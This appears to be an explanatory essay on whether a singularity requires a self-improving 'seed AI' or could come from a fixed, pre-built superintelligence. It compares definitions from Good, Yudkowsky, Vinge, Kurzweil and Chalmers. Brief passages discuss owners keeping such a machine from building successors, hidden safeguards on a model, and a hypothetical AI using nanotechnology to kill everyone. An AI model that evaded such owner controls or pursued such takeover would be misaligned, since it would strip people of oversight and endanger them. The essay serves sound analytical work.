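# Seed AI and pre-built superintelligence: does a singularity require a system that improves itself?

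## What seed AI and pre-built superintelligence are

A seed AI is an artificial intelligence that starts with modest ability and raises it by improving its own design. A pre-built superintelligence is far more able than the best humans in virtually all intellectual work when its makers finish it, and it does not improve afterwards. Both ideas belong to the debate about the technological singularity. The term has several meanings, ranging from the first creation of a mind above the human level to a runaway process in which each machine designs a better one. Writers on the singularity have often treated self-improvement as central to it, and the idea of a pre-built superintelligence is a way to test that view.

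Suppose a company switches on a pre-built superintelligence that is a better physicist than any human physicist and a better negotiator than any diplomat. The company never updates it and it never alters itself, so in ten years it will be exactly as capable as it was on the first day. Some people would call this a singularity because humans would no longer be the most capable minds on Earth. Others would disagree because nothing about the machine is accelerating. The two groups could agree on every fact about the machine and still disagree about what "singularity" means. They could also disagree about how the machine would affect the rest of the world.

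### Good's argument from machine design

The idea linking superhuman machines to runaway improvement comes from I. J. Good, a mathematician who had been chief statistician in Alan Turing's code-breaking team during the Second World War. Good stated it in three sentences in *Speculations Concerning the First Ultraintelligent Machine* (1965), which he noted grew out of talks he gave in October 1962 and January 1963.

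Good defined an ultraintelligent machine as one that can "far surpass all the intellectual activities of any man however clever". Designing machines is one of those activities, so an ultraintelligent machine would surpass every human at it and could design even better machines. Good concluded that there would "unquestionably" be an intelligence explosion, which would leave human intelligence far behind. He also concluded that the first ultraintelligent machine is the last invention people need ever make, provided it is docile enough to tell them how to keep it under control. Shorter quotations tend to drop that condition.

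Good did not spell out part of the middle step. Call the first ultraintelligent machine M1. People designed M1, so human skill is enough to design a machine at M1's level. M1 is a better designer than people are, so if better designers produce better designs, M1 can design a machine, M2, that is better than M1. The same reasoning then applies to M2. The chain continues only while better designers keep producing better designs, so it stops if ability has a ceiling near M1. Each gain must also be big enough to make the next one possible. In *Levels of Organization in General Intelligence*, the AI theorist Eliezer Yudkowsky (2002) compared this to a row of dominoes, where one falling domino may topple a few others or the whole row, depending on how they are arranged.

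The argument doesn't require M1 to change, since M1 can design M2 and go on running as before. Good thought that designing M1 would take a better understanding of the human brain, human thought or both, and as a start he offered a theory of how groups of brain cells embody memory and meaning. He expected M1 to come from human research already above the human level, not from a lesser machine that had improved itself, so it is closer to a pre-built superintelligence than to a seed. Later retellings have blurred this distinction. On his website, Yudkowsky describes the intelligence explosion as a smart enough AI rewriting itself, whereas Good wrote of a machine designing better machines.

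Good also went from saying that a superintelligent machine "could" design better machines to saying that an intelligence explosion "would" follow. Such a machine may never design a better one, because its owners do not ask it to, forbid it, or will not pay for the chips. It can then meet Good's definition without setting off an explosion.

### Where the term "seed AI" comes from

Yudkowsky coined "seed AI" in the late 1990s on mailing lists where a small group of technologists argued about the future. On 7 September 1998 he announced a half-finished text, *Coding a Transhuman AI* (1998), whose alternative titles included "The Art of Seed AIs". In November 1999 a correspondent dismissed the idea as an analogue of biological evolution. Yudkowsky (1999) replied in the post *Re: AI* that he had invented the term, and he defined it. Two days later, in *Re: seed AI*, Yudkowsky (1999) added that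 he had published the term more than eight months earlier, which the 1998 announcement confirms.

Under the 1999 definition, a seed AI understands its own source code and can rewrite both that code and its architecture. It redesigns itself to be more intelligent, uses the new intelligence to redesign itself again, and continues until it reaches the limits of its hardware or is intelligent enough to create nanotechnology. In *The Plan to Singularity*, Yudkowsky (1999) wanted the starting point to be "dumber than human". He named as the best existing example Eurisko, a program by the computer scientist Douglas Lenat that revised its own rules of thumb.

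By 2001 Yudkowsky had developed the idea of seed AI into a long design document, *General Intelligence and Seed AI*. His *Creating Friendly AI 1.0* (2001) builds on that document and defines a seed AI in its glossary as one "designed for self-understanding, self-improvement, and recursive self-improvement". Recursive self-improvement is improvement that also raises the ability to make further improvements.

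A seed AI must both understand how it works and be able to change itself, and a system can have one ability without the other. An optimising compiler, a program that rewrites other programs to make them faster, can make changes without understanding them. Yudkowsky describes it as applying a limited set of rigid routines and finishing once they have found every improvement they can. Humans have the reverse problem, since a neuroscientist may understand a good deal about memory and still have no way to rewire her own neurons. A mature seed AI would need to understand what intelligence is, how its own thinking relates to it, and which lines of code produce that thinking.

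Seed AI differs from building high ability directly mostly in who does the final part of the work. In the direct approach, programmers do all the design work themselves, and the machine's own intelligence plays no part until they have finished. Programmers building a seed AI assemble a crude but complete mind, then use whatever intelligence it has to help with the rest. It starts by working on small parts of itself for which they can supply a clear measure of success. An older version of the Alignment Forum's wiki entry on seed AI also contrasted it with projects that try to create a capable mind straight away.

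Yudkowsky was emphatic that the seed is no shortcut. Without general intelligence a program stays stuck at the compiler's level, so somebody has to solve the hard problem first. Yudkowsky (2002), in *Re: AI: This is how we do it*, guessed that a seed would be 80% the work of building general intelligence, 10% making that intelligence self-improving and 10% making it friendly, his word for benevolent. A pre-built superintelligence would need the 80% as well, and then a great deal more human design work to cover the distance that a seed covers by itself. He thought people badly placed to do that extra work. Humans have no sense organ for code, so a programmer resembles a blind painter putting down one pixel at a time, whereas Yudkowsky (1999), in *Re: Eliezer's Seed AI concept*, called code the environment to which AIs are native. (Parts of this picture he later revised.)

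Yudkowsky (1998), in *Re: Human AI to superhuman*, predicted that a seed AI would improve in sharp jumps with bottlenecks between them, and that progress would be slow only where people stepped in or added computing power. *Human AI to superhuman* (1998), a post from the same exchange, raises the possibility that limited computing power holds an AI at some level above the human one until technology advances. A seed AI stuck there would be as fixed as any pre-built machine. The two could then have the same ability and differ only in how they got it and in whether more hardware would let one of them start improving again.

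Sources differ on how much human help a seed AI may have. *Milestones for GISAI* (Yudkowsky, 2001) describes a path from unintelligent self-modification, through self-modification that draws on general intelligence, to a last stage in which the AI's design skills reach human level or it acquires more hardware. People teach and program the AI throughout. The wiki entry on LessWrong, the forum that Yudkowsky founded, has a stricter definition, in which a seed AI rewrites its source code "without human intervention". By that standard, a system is not a seed AI if engineers take any part in improving it, however much of the improvement it makes itself.

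### Training, weights, scaffold, copies and successors

Yudkowsky was picturing a program that people would write line by line, at least at first. Today's leading systems were made differently, which changes what "improving itself" could mean.

A large language model, the kind of system behind ChatGPT and Claude, computes from a stretch of text how likely each possible next word is (strictly, each next fragment of a word). The computation is simple arithmetic on the text and on a very long list of numbers, the weights. At first the weights are random and the predictions worthless. A training program then takes a passage of real text, has the model predict the next word, and measures the error L, which is large when the model gave the actual word a low probability. For every weight w the program works out how the error would change if that weight were slightly larger, and it nudges the weight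 in the direction that makes the error smaller:

w(new) = w(old) − η × ∂L/∂w

Here η is a small step size. The program repeats this update over trillions of words. In later rounds, the model attempts tasks such as repairing a faulty program, a grader scores the attempts, and similar updates make attempts like the high-scoring ones more likely. The resulting skill is spread across the weights, and nobody writes it down anywhere.

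When training ends, the company saves the weights as a file, puts the model to use, and normally stops using the formula above. A user's question changes the model's input but not its weights, so the weights are the same for the millionth question as for the first. Whatever the model learns in a conversation disappears with the text of that conversation, unless something outside the model saves it.

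A scaffold is the surrounding code and tools through which a model acts. It may let the model run programs, search the web, save notes, or hand a subtask to a fresh run of itself. A better scaffold can let a model do considerably more with the same weights. Because a scaffold is ordinary code, a model can rewrite one, and this is the closest current practice comes to the self-editing program of 1999.

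Copying an AI system is simple because its weights are a file, which a company with enough chips can load ten thousand times. Together the copies do more work than one, but each has the same weights and so the same native ability as the original.

A successor is a new AI system that its makers design or train with the help of an earlier one. It has its own weights, and the earlier system's weights stay unchanged. The distinction between editing a system and producing a successor is less clear when a company continues training old weights instead of starting from random numbers, since the result could be called a modified old model or a new one. Anyone who reports that an AI "improves itself" should therefore say whether the system edits its own weights or scaffold, or helps to produce a successor.

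### Why present AI fits neither picture

Today's models do not qualify as seeds under the 1999 definition. They read source code fluently, but the program that runs a model is short and reveals little about what the model can do. Its abilities are in the weights, which researchers can so far interpret only in part. A model could read every line of its own program and still be unable to identify which of its billions of weights to change to become a better chemist. It also normally has no access to its weights, and people decide when to train it, on what data and with how many chips.

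The same models fit the description of a pre-built system better, at least for a few months. Their weights are fixed and their ability is largely set at release, even if they are not superintelligent across the board. The company then replaces each model with a more capable one that the old model helped to make. Engineers at the leading laboratories have models write much of the code that goes into the next model, and use them to produce practice problems and grade answers.

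Whether the AI improves itself depends on what "the AI" means. A company together with its models does improve itself, with people still in the loop, but a single file of weights does not. A scale that Yudkowsky proposed in 2002 fits this situation better than either pure case, because it treats self-improvement as a matter of degree. It sorts an AI's development by who drives it. At the lowest stage, the AI does no more for its programmers than an ordinary compiler would. Further up, it improves a handful of its own components, and later it does a significant portion of the work. At the highest stage listed, it makes the same kinds of improvement as the programmers, but they are better at it or have more time. Yudkowsky ended the list there, though he acknowledged that the obvious next stages were an AI that contributes as much as people and then one that contributes more. He had in mind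 one program that its programmers keep developing, but the scale works equally well for a series of successors.

### Being a singularity and causing one

Whether a pre-built superintelligence can be the singularity depends first on what "singularity" means. In 1999, Yudkowsky used the word for the technological creation of a smarter-than-human intelligence. By that definition, switching the machine on is the entire singularity. If the word means a series of increasingly capable machines, a single machine that stays as it is can be at most one machine in that series.

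Definitions cannot settle whether a pre-built superintelligence could cause a singularity, because that depends on the machine's effects. It could start the kind of explosion Good described by designing a better machine, even if it never changed itself. If its owners forbade that, it could still speed up everything else. *Preparing for the Intelligence Explosion* (2025), from the research group Forethought, argues that AI able to accelerate research could drive a century of technological progress in a few years. But that forecast is about research-accelerating AI in general, so it does not automatically apply to a machine that never improves, which needs a separate calculation.

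Humans are the one known case of a fixed kind of mind driving an accelerating process. Yudkowsky points out that cultural knowledge grew exponentially after modern humans appeared, while their brains stayed essentially the same, because acquiring knowledge made it easier to acquire more. He called this weak self-improvement: an improver of constant intelligence works on a store of material, and gains in the store make further gains easier. In strong self-improvement, the kind a seed AI would undergo, those gains also make the improver more intelligent. Yudkowsky drew the distinction to warn against judging seed AI by human history, but the same example counts in favour of a pre-built superintelligence that stays fixed, because human minds did not have to change for the world around them to change at a growing rate. However, human culture had at least fifty thousand years, and a pre-built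 superintelligence would have to bring about something comparable within years or decades before many people would call it a singularity.

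## Choosing a definition of the singularity

Even people who expect a singularity do not agree on what the word means. AISafety.info, a website of introductory articles on AI risk, notes that writers have used it inconsistently and that AI alignment researchers, who try to make AI systems do what people intend, no longer use it much. Those who still do usually mean one of three things: a time when technology changes human life beyond recognition, the arrival of a mind more capable than any human's, or a chain of machines in which each designs a better one.

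Whether a pre-built superintelligence could bring about a singularity depends on the definition. To separate the machine's own effects from those of any AI it might build, suppose its owners let it do any work except help design a more able AI, and suppose it obeys. It can develop medicines, run companies and design computer chips, and the owners can run as many copies as they can pay for. Whatever follows is then the work of a machine that never improves and has no successor.

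In a post for the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, Yudkowsky (2007) sorted views of the singularity into three schools, each with a modest core claim and a much bolder strong claim. The Accelerating Change school's core claim is that technological change feeds on itself, so the recent past is a poor guide to how much change to expect. Its strong claim is that this change follows smooth curves, so forecasters can date future inventions fairly precisely. The Event Horizon school's core claim is that minds better than human ones will make the future different in kind from anything before. Its strong claim is that people cannot predict that future at all. The Intelligence Explosion school's core claim is that technology that improves intelligence creates a feedback loop, because better minds can improve intelligence further. Its strong claim is that each improvement leads, on average,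 to more than one further improvement of similar size, until the process reaches physical limits.

Yudkowsky thinks the core claims support one another, while the strong claims tend to conflict. For example, suppose someone extends today's trend in computing power to 2099, past the arrival of smarter-than-human AI. Making any such prediction contradicts the strong Event Horizon claim, and predicting so slow a rise contradicts the strong Intelligence Explosion claim. But the core claims don't imply one another. A pre-built superintelligence would fit the core Event Horizon claim, because smarter-than-human minds would exist from the day it started, but not the core Intelligence Explosion claim, because those minds would not go on to improve their own intelligence.

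### A change in human life

In *John von Neumann*, an obituary of his friend and fellow mathematician, Stanislaw Ulam (1958) recalled a conversation about the accelerating progress of technology and changes in how people live. He wrote that these seemed to be leading towards "some essential singularity in the history of the race", after which "human affairs, as we know them" would have to end. The obituary has only one sentence on the subject, and it does not mention intelligent machines. Later writers print the wording as von Neumann's, but it may be Ulam's own, since he put no quotation marks around it. Just before that sentence, Ulam quotes von Neumann's worry that people might one day lose their curiosity about science and turn to "entirely different things".

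In this sense, the singularity is the point at which human affairs as people know them end, and acceleration is the sign that this point is near. A pre-built superintelligence causes a singularity only if it brings society to that point. It could do this even if its ability stayed constant, for example by doing nearly all paid work more cheaply than people can. It could also leave human affairs much as they were, if its owners only asked it to prove theorems.

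In *The Six Epochs*, the opening chapter of *The Singularity Is Near*, the inventor Ray Kurzweil (2005) defined the singularity as a future period in which technology will change so fast, and with such deep effects, that human life will be "irreversibly transformed". He estimated that the rate of innovation doubles every decade, so the twenty-first century would see about 20,000 years of progress at the pace of the early 2000s. In his account, growth stays finite throughout, and the singularity would look like a break in history only to people with unenhanced brains.

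Kurzweil expected self-improvement but left it out of his definition of the singularity. One of his examples shows how much it adds. He imagines 1,000 scientists, each 1,000 times as intelligent as today's and thinking 1,000 times as fast, so that a calendar year is like a millennium to them. So far, this is a team of pre-built superintelligences. Kurzweil then adds that the scientists would make themselves more intelligent still, because their intelligence is "no longer of fixed capacity", and that once they are a million times as fast and as intelligent, an hour would yield a century of progress. Without self-improvement, they would still do a thousand years of superhuman thinking every calendar year, but that rate would never rise.

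That could well transform human life, provided a shortage of thought was what held progress back. A thousand years of thinking won't make a crop ripen sooner, and a clinical trial still has to follow its patients. A pre-built superintelligence therefore counts under Kurzweil's definition only if its effects are fast and deep enough. (He also expected people to merge with their machines, so a superintelligence that stood apart from humanity would not match his picture of the future, although the definition itself does not require a merger.)

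In *The Singularity*, the philosopher David Chalmers (2010) separates three senses of the word. His "loose" sense, the relevant one here, is ever more rapid technological change that leads to unpredictable consequences. Unlike Kurzweil's short definition, it requires the pace of change to keep rising. A machine that raised the pace of invention once and held it there would not produce a singularity in this sense unless something else, such as a growing number of copies, kept the pace rising.

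Yudkowsky mentions an older definition from the Extropians, a group of technology enthusiasts, who used "singularity" to mean the time when technology develops fastest, just before it starts to slow. This definition fits a fixed machine better than any other. Such a machine might produce a burst of discoveries and then slow down as it used up the ones within its reach. Yudkowsky rejected the definition because it came with no argument for why that moment matters.

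### The arrival of a greater mind

Vernor Vinge's *The Coming Technological Singularity* (1993) did the most to popularize the term "singularity". Vinge predicted a change comparable to the rise of human life on Earth, caused by "the imminent creation by technology of entities with greater than human intelligence". He wrote that he would be surprised if "this event" came before 2005 or after 2030. He then described the consequences and concluded that it was fair to call "this event" a singularity. On the most natural reading, the event is the creation of a superhuman mind, so a pre-built superintelligence qualifies as soon as it runs, regardless of its origin. Vinge listed four routes to such a mind, including computer networks that "wake up" and biological improvements to the human brain, and none of them requires a machine that improves itself.

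Elsewhere in the essay, Vinge twice named the essence of the singularity and gave two different answers. Commenting on von Neumann, he wrote that "the superhumanity is the essence". Later, imagining a future in which the singularity never comes, he wrote of "the intellectual runaway which is the essence". The two answers conflict only if a superhuman mind arrives without a runaway, a case he never considered. In both passages he was contrasting the singularity with a future that has no superhuman minds. Von Neumann seemed to him to be thinking of normal progress, and in the failed future computer hardware stops improving and no superhuman mind ever appears. This favours defining the singularity as the arrival of superhuman intelligence and treating the runaway as a consequence Vinge confidently expected.

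He argues for the runaway on the grounds that progress will be much more rapid when greater-than-human intelligence drives it, and will probably include the creation of still more intelligent entities on a still shorter time scale. He also draws an analogy with evolution. Animals mostly adapt no faster than natural selection works, whereas humans can solve many problems thousands of times faster by trying out "what if" questions in their heads. Machines that run such trials at much higher speeds would be as far from the human past as humans are from the lower animals.

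Without the successors, the second part no longer holds, and neither do the shrinking time scale and the "exponential runaway" that Vinge drew from it. The other two parts still hold, because a mind can speed up progress without improving, as human brains did, but progress would then jump to a faster pace only once.

Vinge predicted that developments people had expected in "a million years", if ever, would likely come within the next century. A fixed machine working at a steady rate would have to make progress 10,000 times faster than expected to achieve that. If it were only 20 times faster, the same developments would take 50,000 years. A fixed machine has to supply the whole speed-up itself, whereas a series of ever more able machines could reach it even if no early member came close.

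A pre-built superintelligence would also be unpredictable in the sense that gives the Event Horizon school its name, though less so. Yudkowsky illustrates this unpredictability with Deep Blue, the chess computer that beat the world champion in 1997. To know where it will move, you must play as well as it does. The same would be true of a pre-built superintelligence, even after a thousand days. But by then people would have learned a good deal about which jobs it does well and where it fails. That knowledge would stay valid because the machine doesn't change, whereas a series of successors would keep making it obsolete.

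Vinge wrote that no mind of constant capacity could live forever, because within a few thousand years it would be repeating itself like a "tape loop". He was writing about immortal people, but a fast machine would reach that point much sooner. At a million times human speed, a figure he uses elsewhere in the essay, 3,000 years of thought take about 26 hours. But the problem applies to a single continuous train of thought, so owners could avoid it by repeatedly starting fresh copies from the same file.

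Some later definitions combine the arrival of superintelligence with its effects. Transpolitica's *What is the Singularity?* describes an unprecedented radical discontinuity in human history, set off by the emergence of AIs comprehensively more intelligent than humans. Under this definition, the arrival of a superintelligence would not count as a singularity unless it caused such a discontinuity.

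### A chain of better machines

Chalmers prefers what he calls the core sense of "singularity", an intelligence explosion through the mechanism Good described, in which each machine designs a better one. He uses AI+ for a system more intelligent than the most intelligent human, and AI++, or superintelligence, for one at least as far beyond the most intelligent human as that human is beyond a mouse. His basic argument is that there will be AI+, and that if there is AI+, there will be AI++, so there will be AI++.

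A pre-built superintelligence that clears this high bar makes the conclusion true as soon as its makers finish it. It does so without the step from AI+ to AI++ that the argument is about. The core sense names a route to superintelligence, so it excludes a machine that neither came by that route nor sets anything else on it. (If a chain of earlier machines had designed it, there would have been a singularity in the core sense, and the pre-built machine would be its last product.)

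The owners' ban is what Chalmers calls a "defeater", which is anything that prevents intelligent systems from using their capacity to create other intelligent systems. His examples are disasters, disinclination and active prevention, and the ban is a form of active prevention. If his argument is right, the machine could start an explosion but its owners are stopping it, so the core sense excludes the machine only while the ban holds.

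In Chalmers's very strict sense, a singularity is a point at which speed and intelligence go to infinity. He accepts that the known laws of physics do not allow unlimited growth, so this definition excludes nearly everything, including a pre-built superintelligence. It therefore does not help in judging a particular machine.

In *Against the singularity hypothesis*, the philosopher David Thorstad puts the chain of machines in a form that is easier to check, which he takes from a 2012 essay collection edited by Amnon Eden and colleagues. A singularity hypothesis is a claim that the growth of some quantity will accelerate and lead to a break in human history. Thorstad chooses the general intelligence of self-improving artificial agents as the quantity. For the hypothesis to be true, their intelligence must grow at an accelerating rate for a sustained period, until agents orders of magnitude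 more intelligent than people control human destiny.

A pre-built superintelligence could satisfy much of this definition. It has the required lead over humans from the start, and people might hand it control of their affairs or lose control to it. It fails the growth requirement because its intelligence jumps once and then stays flat. But if the definition measured growth in discoveries per year or economic output instead of intelligence, one would have to work out whether those would accelerate before excluding the machine. Thorstad sets such economic claims aside as weaker and highly contentious, though he thinks they merit serious consideration.

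Eden later gave a shorter version on the collection's website, *Singularity Hypotheses*, listing the features of a singularity as superintelligence, acceleration and discontinuity. This version requires superintelligence but doesn't specify what must accelerate. A pre-built superintelligence would have the first feature from the start, but would meet the other two criteria only if its effects involved acceleration and discontinuity.

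### Intelligence explosion and speed explosion

A machine can also improve by doing the same thinking in less time. Chalmers treats speed and intelligence as separate, so a system that only runs faster does not count as more intelligent. He distinguishes an intelligence explosion from a speed explosion, an idea he traces to a 1985 article by the AI researcher Ray Solomonoff.

The argument for a speed explosion starts from the observation that computing speed doubles at regular intervals, say every two years. Suppose that human-level AI systems take over the work of designing processors. After two years they have doubled processor speed, and they move to the new processors. They now do two years' worth of thinking in one calendar year, so the next doubling takes a year, and the ones after that take six months, three months and six weeks. The intervals shrink towards a limit, but physics would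 prevent anyone from reaching it.

The designers in this story only have ideas that the original designers could have had, but they have them sooner. So a speed explosion can happen without an intelligence explosion. Vinge called a human-equivalent mind running very fast "weak superhumanity" and something beyond that "strong superhumanity." He explained why the weak kind might disappoint by asking whether a thousand years of a dog's thinking would add up to any human insight.

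Conversely, an intelligence explosion could happen without a speed explosion. If each generation of machines designs a more intelligent one, but every generation runs at the same speed and takes ten years to finish its design, then a century brings ten rounds of improvement and no gain in speed. The two explosions can also be combined. In Chalmers's example, each machine needs two years of its own time to produce one that is twice as fast and 10% more intelligent.

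A pre-built superintelligence can take part in a speed explosion, even under the owners' ban. It may design faster chips, and the owners may run its unchanged weights on them. It would then design the next chips sooner, and the cycle could repeat without any change in its ability. Chalmers mentions in passing a third kind of growth, a population explosion in the number of artificial researchers. Owners could also bring this about with a fixed machine by copying it. Neither explosion would be a singularity in his core sense, which requires intelligence itself to rise.

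However, chip design is a doubtful example of pure thinking. The argument measures time in years of the designers' work, but a new chip also needs a factory, tools and test runs. Once thinking takes up only a small part of the development cycle, faster thinking barely shortens it. How far a speed explosion would get therefore depends on how much of the work happens outside the computer.

### The verdicts compared

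The table gives each definition's verdict on a pre-built superintelligence whose owners forbid it to help design a more able AI.

| Definition | Counts on arrival | Counts only if it causes further change | Excluded by definition |
|---|---|---|---|
| Von Neumann, as Ulam reported him | | Human affairs as people know them must come to an end | |
| Kurzweil; Accelerating Change school | | Technology must change fast enough to transform human life for good | |
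| Chalmers, loose sense | | Technological change must keep speeding up, with unpredictable results | |
| Extropian turning point | | Technology must develop at its fastest ever and then slow | |
| Vinge, superhuman mind; Event Horizon school | A greater-than-human mind exists | | |
| Vinge, intellectual runaway | | | No more able mind follows |
| Transpolitica | | A radical break in history must follow | |
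| Eden, on *Singularity Hypotheses* | | Something must accelerate and history must break | |
| Speed explosion | | The machine must keep designing faster chips for itself | |
| Chalmers, core sense; Intelligence Explosion school | | | No machine designs a better one |
| Thorstad | | | The machine's intelligence does not grow |
| Chalmers, very strict sense | | | Neither speed nor intelligence becomes infinite |

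If the owners lifted the ban, Vinge's runaway, Chalmers's core sense and Thorstad's hypothesis would move from the last column to the middle one. Under these definitions, the machine would then count as the start of a singularity if it designed a more able AI that did the same. Thorstad writes of self-improving agents, but he introduces the idea by quoting Good, whose machines design other machines, so a chain of successors should fit his hypothesis. The entry for the very strict sense would not move.

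### How much of the dispute is about the word

The philosopher William James told a story about a man who walks round a tree while a squirrel on the trunk keeps to the far side, always facing him. People can argue about whether the man goes round the squirrel, but they have nothing left to dispute once they separate two meanings of "going round". He does go round it if the phrase means being north, east, south and west of the squirrel in turn, but not if it means being in front of it, then beside it, then behind it.

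Chalmers, in *Verbal Disputes* (2011), retells the story and offers a test for harder cases. He calls a dispute verbal when it arises wholly from disagreement about what a term means. The test is to ban the term and its undisputed synonyms, then look for a sentence in the remaining vocabulary that the parties still disagree about, where the disagreement is about the world and is part of the original dispute. The dispute has substance if they find such a sentence and is almost certainly verbal if they can't. The exceptions are words for very basic concepts such as "good", where a ban may leave people unable to state a real disagreement. "Singularity" isn't one of those, because every sense of it in the table is defined in other words.

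Suppose that Ines, who follows Vinge, calls a pre-built superintelligence the singularity, and that Karl, who follows Chalmers's core sense, does not. Without using the word, they can still agree that a mind far more able than any human exists and that no machine is designing a better machine. If they also agree about what will happen next, they disagree only about what "singularity" means.

Forecasts of the singularity can also be misread when their definitions differ. Vinge expected the creation of a superhuman mind between 2005 and 2030, whereas Kurzweil expected growth to look vertical before the middle of the century. Both could turn out right, because Vinge was predicting an event and Kurzweil a pace of change.

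Now suppose Karl also thinks a machine without successors would bring a burst of inventions, after which life would settle down, while Ines thinks life would never settle down. They can state this disagreement without the word "singularity", and it is about the world. Resolving it might not end their original dispute, though. If Ines turned out to be right, Karl could accept that human life had changed for good and still refuse to call it a singularity, because no machine had built a better one. Their dispute over the label was verbal, and it had obscured a real disagreement about the machine's effects. Chalmers thinks one of the main uses of the test is to turn people's attention to such nearby questions.

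With the word gone, the disagreements that remain about a pre-built superintelligence come down to five questions:

1. Can people build a superintelligence that arrives at its full ability, and would it stay as they built it? AISafety.info notes that a sudden jump to superintelligence does not require recursive self-improvement. It adds that Yudkowsky now thinks ordinary improvement of AI by people may produce big enough leaps first.
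2. How much faster would research and the economy move with many copies of a mind that never improves?
3. Would the gain come once, or would it keep compounding?
4. Would anyone use the machine to build a more able successor, and how far do AI systems already help to build theirs?
5. Would its discoveries and products change human life beyond recognition, and what would people notice first?

*Verbal Disputes and the Varieties of Verbalness* (Vermeulen 2018) argues that accounts such as Chalmers's, which focus on the meaning of the disputed statement, miss some merely verbal disputes. That matters little for these five questions, since each is about events that people could observe. Miranda Vilchis raises an objection to the test that bears more directly on the singularity, distinguishing disputes about concepts from disputes about terms and disputes about things. Ines and Karl might agree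 on the facts and on how people use the word, but still disagree about which concept is worth having a word for.

### A mechanism or a result

Chalmers would tell people who disagree about the definition to ask what they want the concept for, rather than what the singularity really is. The narrow sense, an intelligence explosion, is useful for explanation because it names a mechanism. Observers can measure whether each generation of machines designs a better one, and whether the gains grow or shrink. The mechanism also shows where people could intervene, since a ban on successors would stop the process. The broad sense, an end to human affairs as we know them, offers no comparable mechanism. Farming ended human affairs as hunter-gatherers knew them, so on a generous reading of von Neumann's phrase the singularity happened thousands of years ago.

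The broad sense of "singularity" captures what people care about. In the core sense, a chain of ever more able machines in a sealed laboratory would be a singularity even if they worked only on a private branch of mathematics and reported nothing, so that nobody outside had any reason to notice. The core sense would also exclude a pre-built superintelligence that cured most diseases and took over most jobs.

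Chalmers defends the narrow sense, but his argument gives the best support for the broad one. He writes that people care about the singularity because they care about explosions in particular capacities, such as the capacity to do science, make weapons or bring about world peace. Most of these capacities do not amplify themselves. A machine that is better at making peace, for example, is not necessarily better at making peacemaking machines. These capacities would rise only if they were linked to one that does amplify itself, such as programming ability, and he considers it an open question which of them have such a link. The explosion therefore matters in his argument as a way of obtaining capacities that people value or fear. A pre-built superintelligence would supply those capacities directly, but only at one level, while an explosion might keep raising them, so the mechanism still matters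 to anyone who wants to know how far the change will go.

The definitions in the middle column are the most useful for judging whether a pre-built superintelligence would bring about a singularity, because only they base the answer on the machine's effects. "Intelligence explosion" can still be used to name the mechanism, and people who use it that way can ask whether a transformation of human life would need one.

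## Deciding whether a pre-built superintelligence is possible and would stay as built

Good's argument that a superhuman machine could design a better one is also an objection to pre-built superintelligence. A superintelligence is by definition far better than the best humans at virtually all intellectual work, including designing AI, so one that cannot produce anything better than itself looks like a contradiction.

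Notation from Chalmers makes the objection precise. Let G(x) stand for the ability of x, and G′(x) for the highest ability that x could give to a system of its own making. Call the superintelligence S and the people who built it H. Then:

G′(S) > G′(H) ≥ G(S)

The right-hand part holds because H built S. The left-hand part holds if S is a better designer than H. Together they imply G′(S) > G(S), so S could make something more capable than itself.

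The left-hand part is less certain than it looks. The definition compares S with the best individual humans, but H might be a company of several thousand people with years of results to use. One copy of S could outperform each of them but not all of them together, although running enough copies should close that gap. A harder problem is that even a better designer can't improve on a result that is already the best possible. For example, a computer can play noughts and crosses perfectly, but so can a careful ten-year-old, so more skill wouldn't help the computer beat her.

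### Four senses of "cannot"

Someone who thinks a pre-built superintelligence is possible can answer the objection by explaining what would stop the machine from designing a better AI. It may lack the skill, the means or the will, or there may be no better AI to design.

A lack of skill is the hardest to reconcile with the definition. The words "virtually all" allow a few exceptions, so a machine could in principle beat everyone at everything except AI design. (Good's definition covers all intellectual activities, without exception.) Chalmers accepts that intelligence might correlate only weakly with design ability. But AI design draws on programming, mathematics, statistics and planning experiments, and it would be very strange for a machine far better than people at each of these to be worse than they are at combining them.

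It is easier to believe that a superintelligence might not understand its own mind. Soares, in *Why all the fuss about recursive self-improvement?*, thinks the first general AI's mind could be so complex and messy that the AI masters nanotechnology well enough to kill everyone before it works out how to improve itself. Today's networks make this plausible, because their weights are unreadable. But people produce those networks without understanding them, by running a training process. A machine that could not understand its own weights well enough to edit them could still build a successor by running a similar process with better data and a better learning rule. If it could not do even that, it would be worse than its makers at their own job, and better described as a very powerful specialist than as a superintelligence.

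Makers can also create a gap on purpose. The software developer Simon Willison reported that Anthropic had announced hidden safeguards on its model Fable 5, which make it less effective on some requests, for example by altering the prompt or steering the model's internal activity. Anthropic expected them to affect about 0.03% of traffic. Willison noted that an article linked as justification discussed recursive self-improvement, and found the reasoning "pretty science-fiction". Whether such a model lacks a skill depends on what counts as the model, since the company may still be able to use a skill that its customers can't.

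S can have the ability to improve itself or build a successor but lack the means. To edit itself, it needs write access to its own weights. To build a successor, it needs chips, electricity, data and permission to start a long training run. S would still be a superintelligence without them. Chalmers calls such obstacles situational defeaters, meaning circumstances that keep a system from using a capacity it has. He admits that the border is blurred, because one could also say that a system with too few resources never had the capacity. The bigger weakness of relying on these obstacles is that S could dictate a better training method to an engineer in an afternoon. Owners who want no successor therefore have to control what S tells people as well as what it can access.

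S would also still be a superintelligence if it were able to build a better AI but didn't do so, just as a surgeon is no less skilled for refusing to operate on herself. S may have no goal that a better AI would serve, its makers may have trained it to decline such work, or its owners may forbid the work and S may comply.

If no better AI is possible, the inequality fails, because nobody's G′ can exceed the ceiling. Chalmers finds it unlikely that human intelligence is near an upper limit, since it would be surprising if evolution had stopped there. This is a good argument about human brains but a much weaker one about S, which starts far above them. *From Seed AI to Technological Singularity via Recursively Self-Improving Software* (Yampolskiy, 2015) treats limits on computation as one restriction on recursive self-improvement. Diminishing returns can also create a ceiling, even without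 a physical limit. If one redesign adds 10% to a system's ability, the next 5%, the next 2.5% and so on, the total gain never passes about 21%, however many rounds follow.

Applying Good's argument to teaching shows how the limits of what is being improved can stop an explosion. In his reply to critics, Chalmers recalls a teacher at a talk in Berkeley who proposed a "superteacher", someone taught to surpass every existing teacher. Since teachers can teach other teachers, a superteacher could produce even better ones, and a teaching explosion would follow, though few people expect this to happen. Chalmers suggests that the capacity of pupils' brains may bring diminishing returns, and that a teacher who is 10% better may not produce pupils who are 10% better at teaching. As long as better brains remain possible, a defender of the intelligence explosion can reasonably answer that AI designers,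 unlike teachers, can change the brain as well as the lesson.

A machine at the ceiling would be the purest case of a pre-built superintelligence, because no change of owner or policy could start it improving. It also has the least evidence behind it, since nobody knows where the ceiling is. More ordinarily, S might not improve itself because it lacks the means or the will. Those cases are enough to show that the idea isn't contradictory, since S could be able to design something better and never do it, but they give no assurance that S will stay that way.

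### Extendible methods

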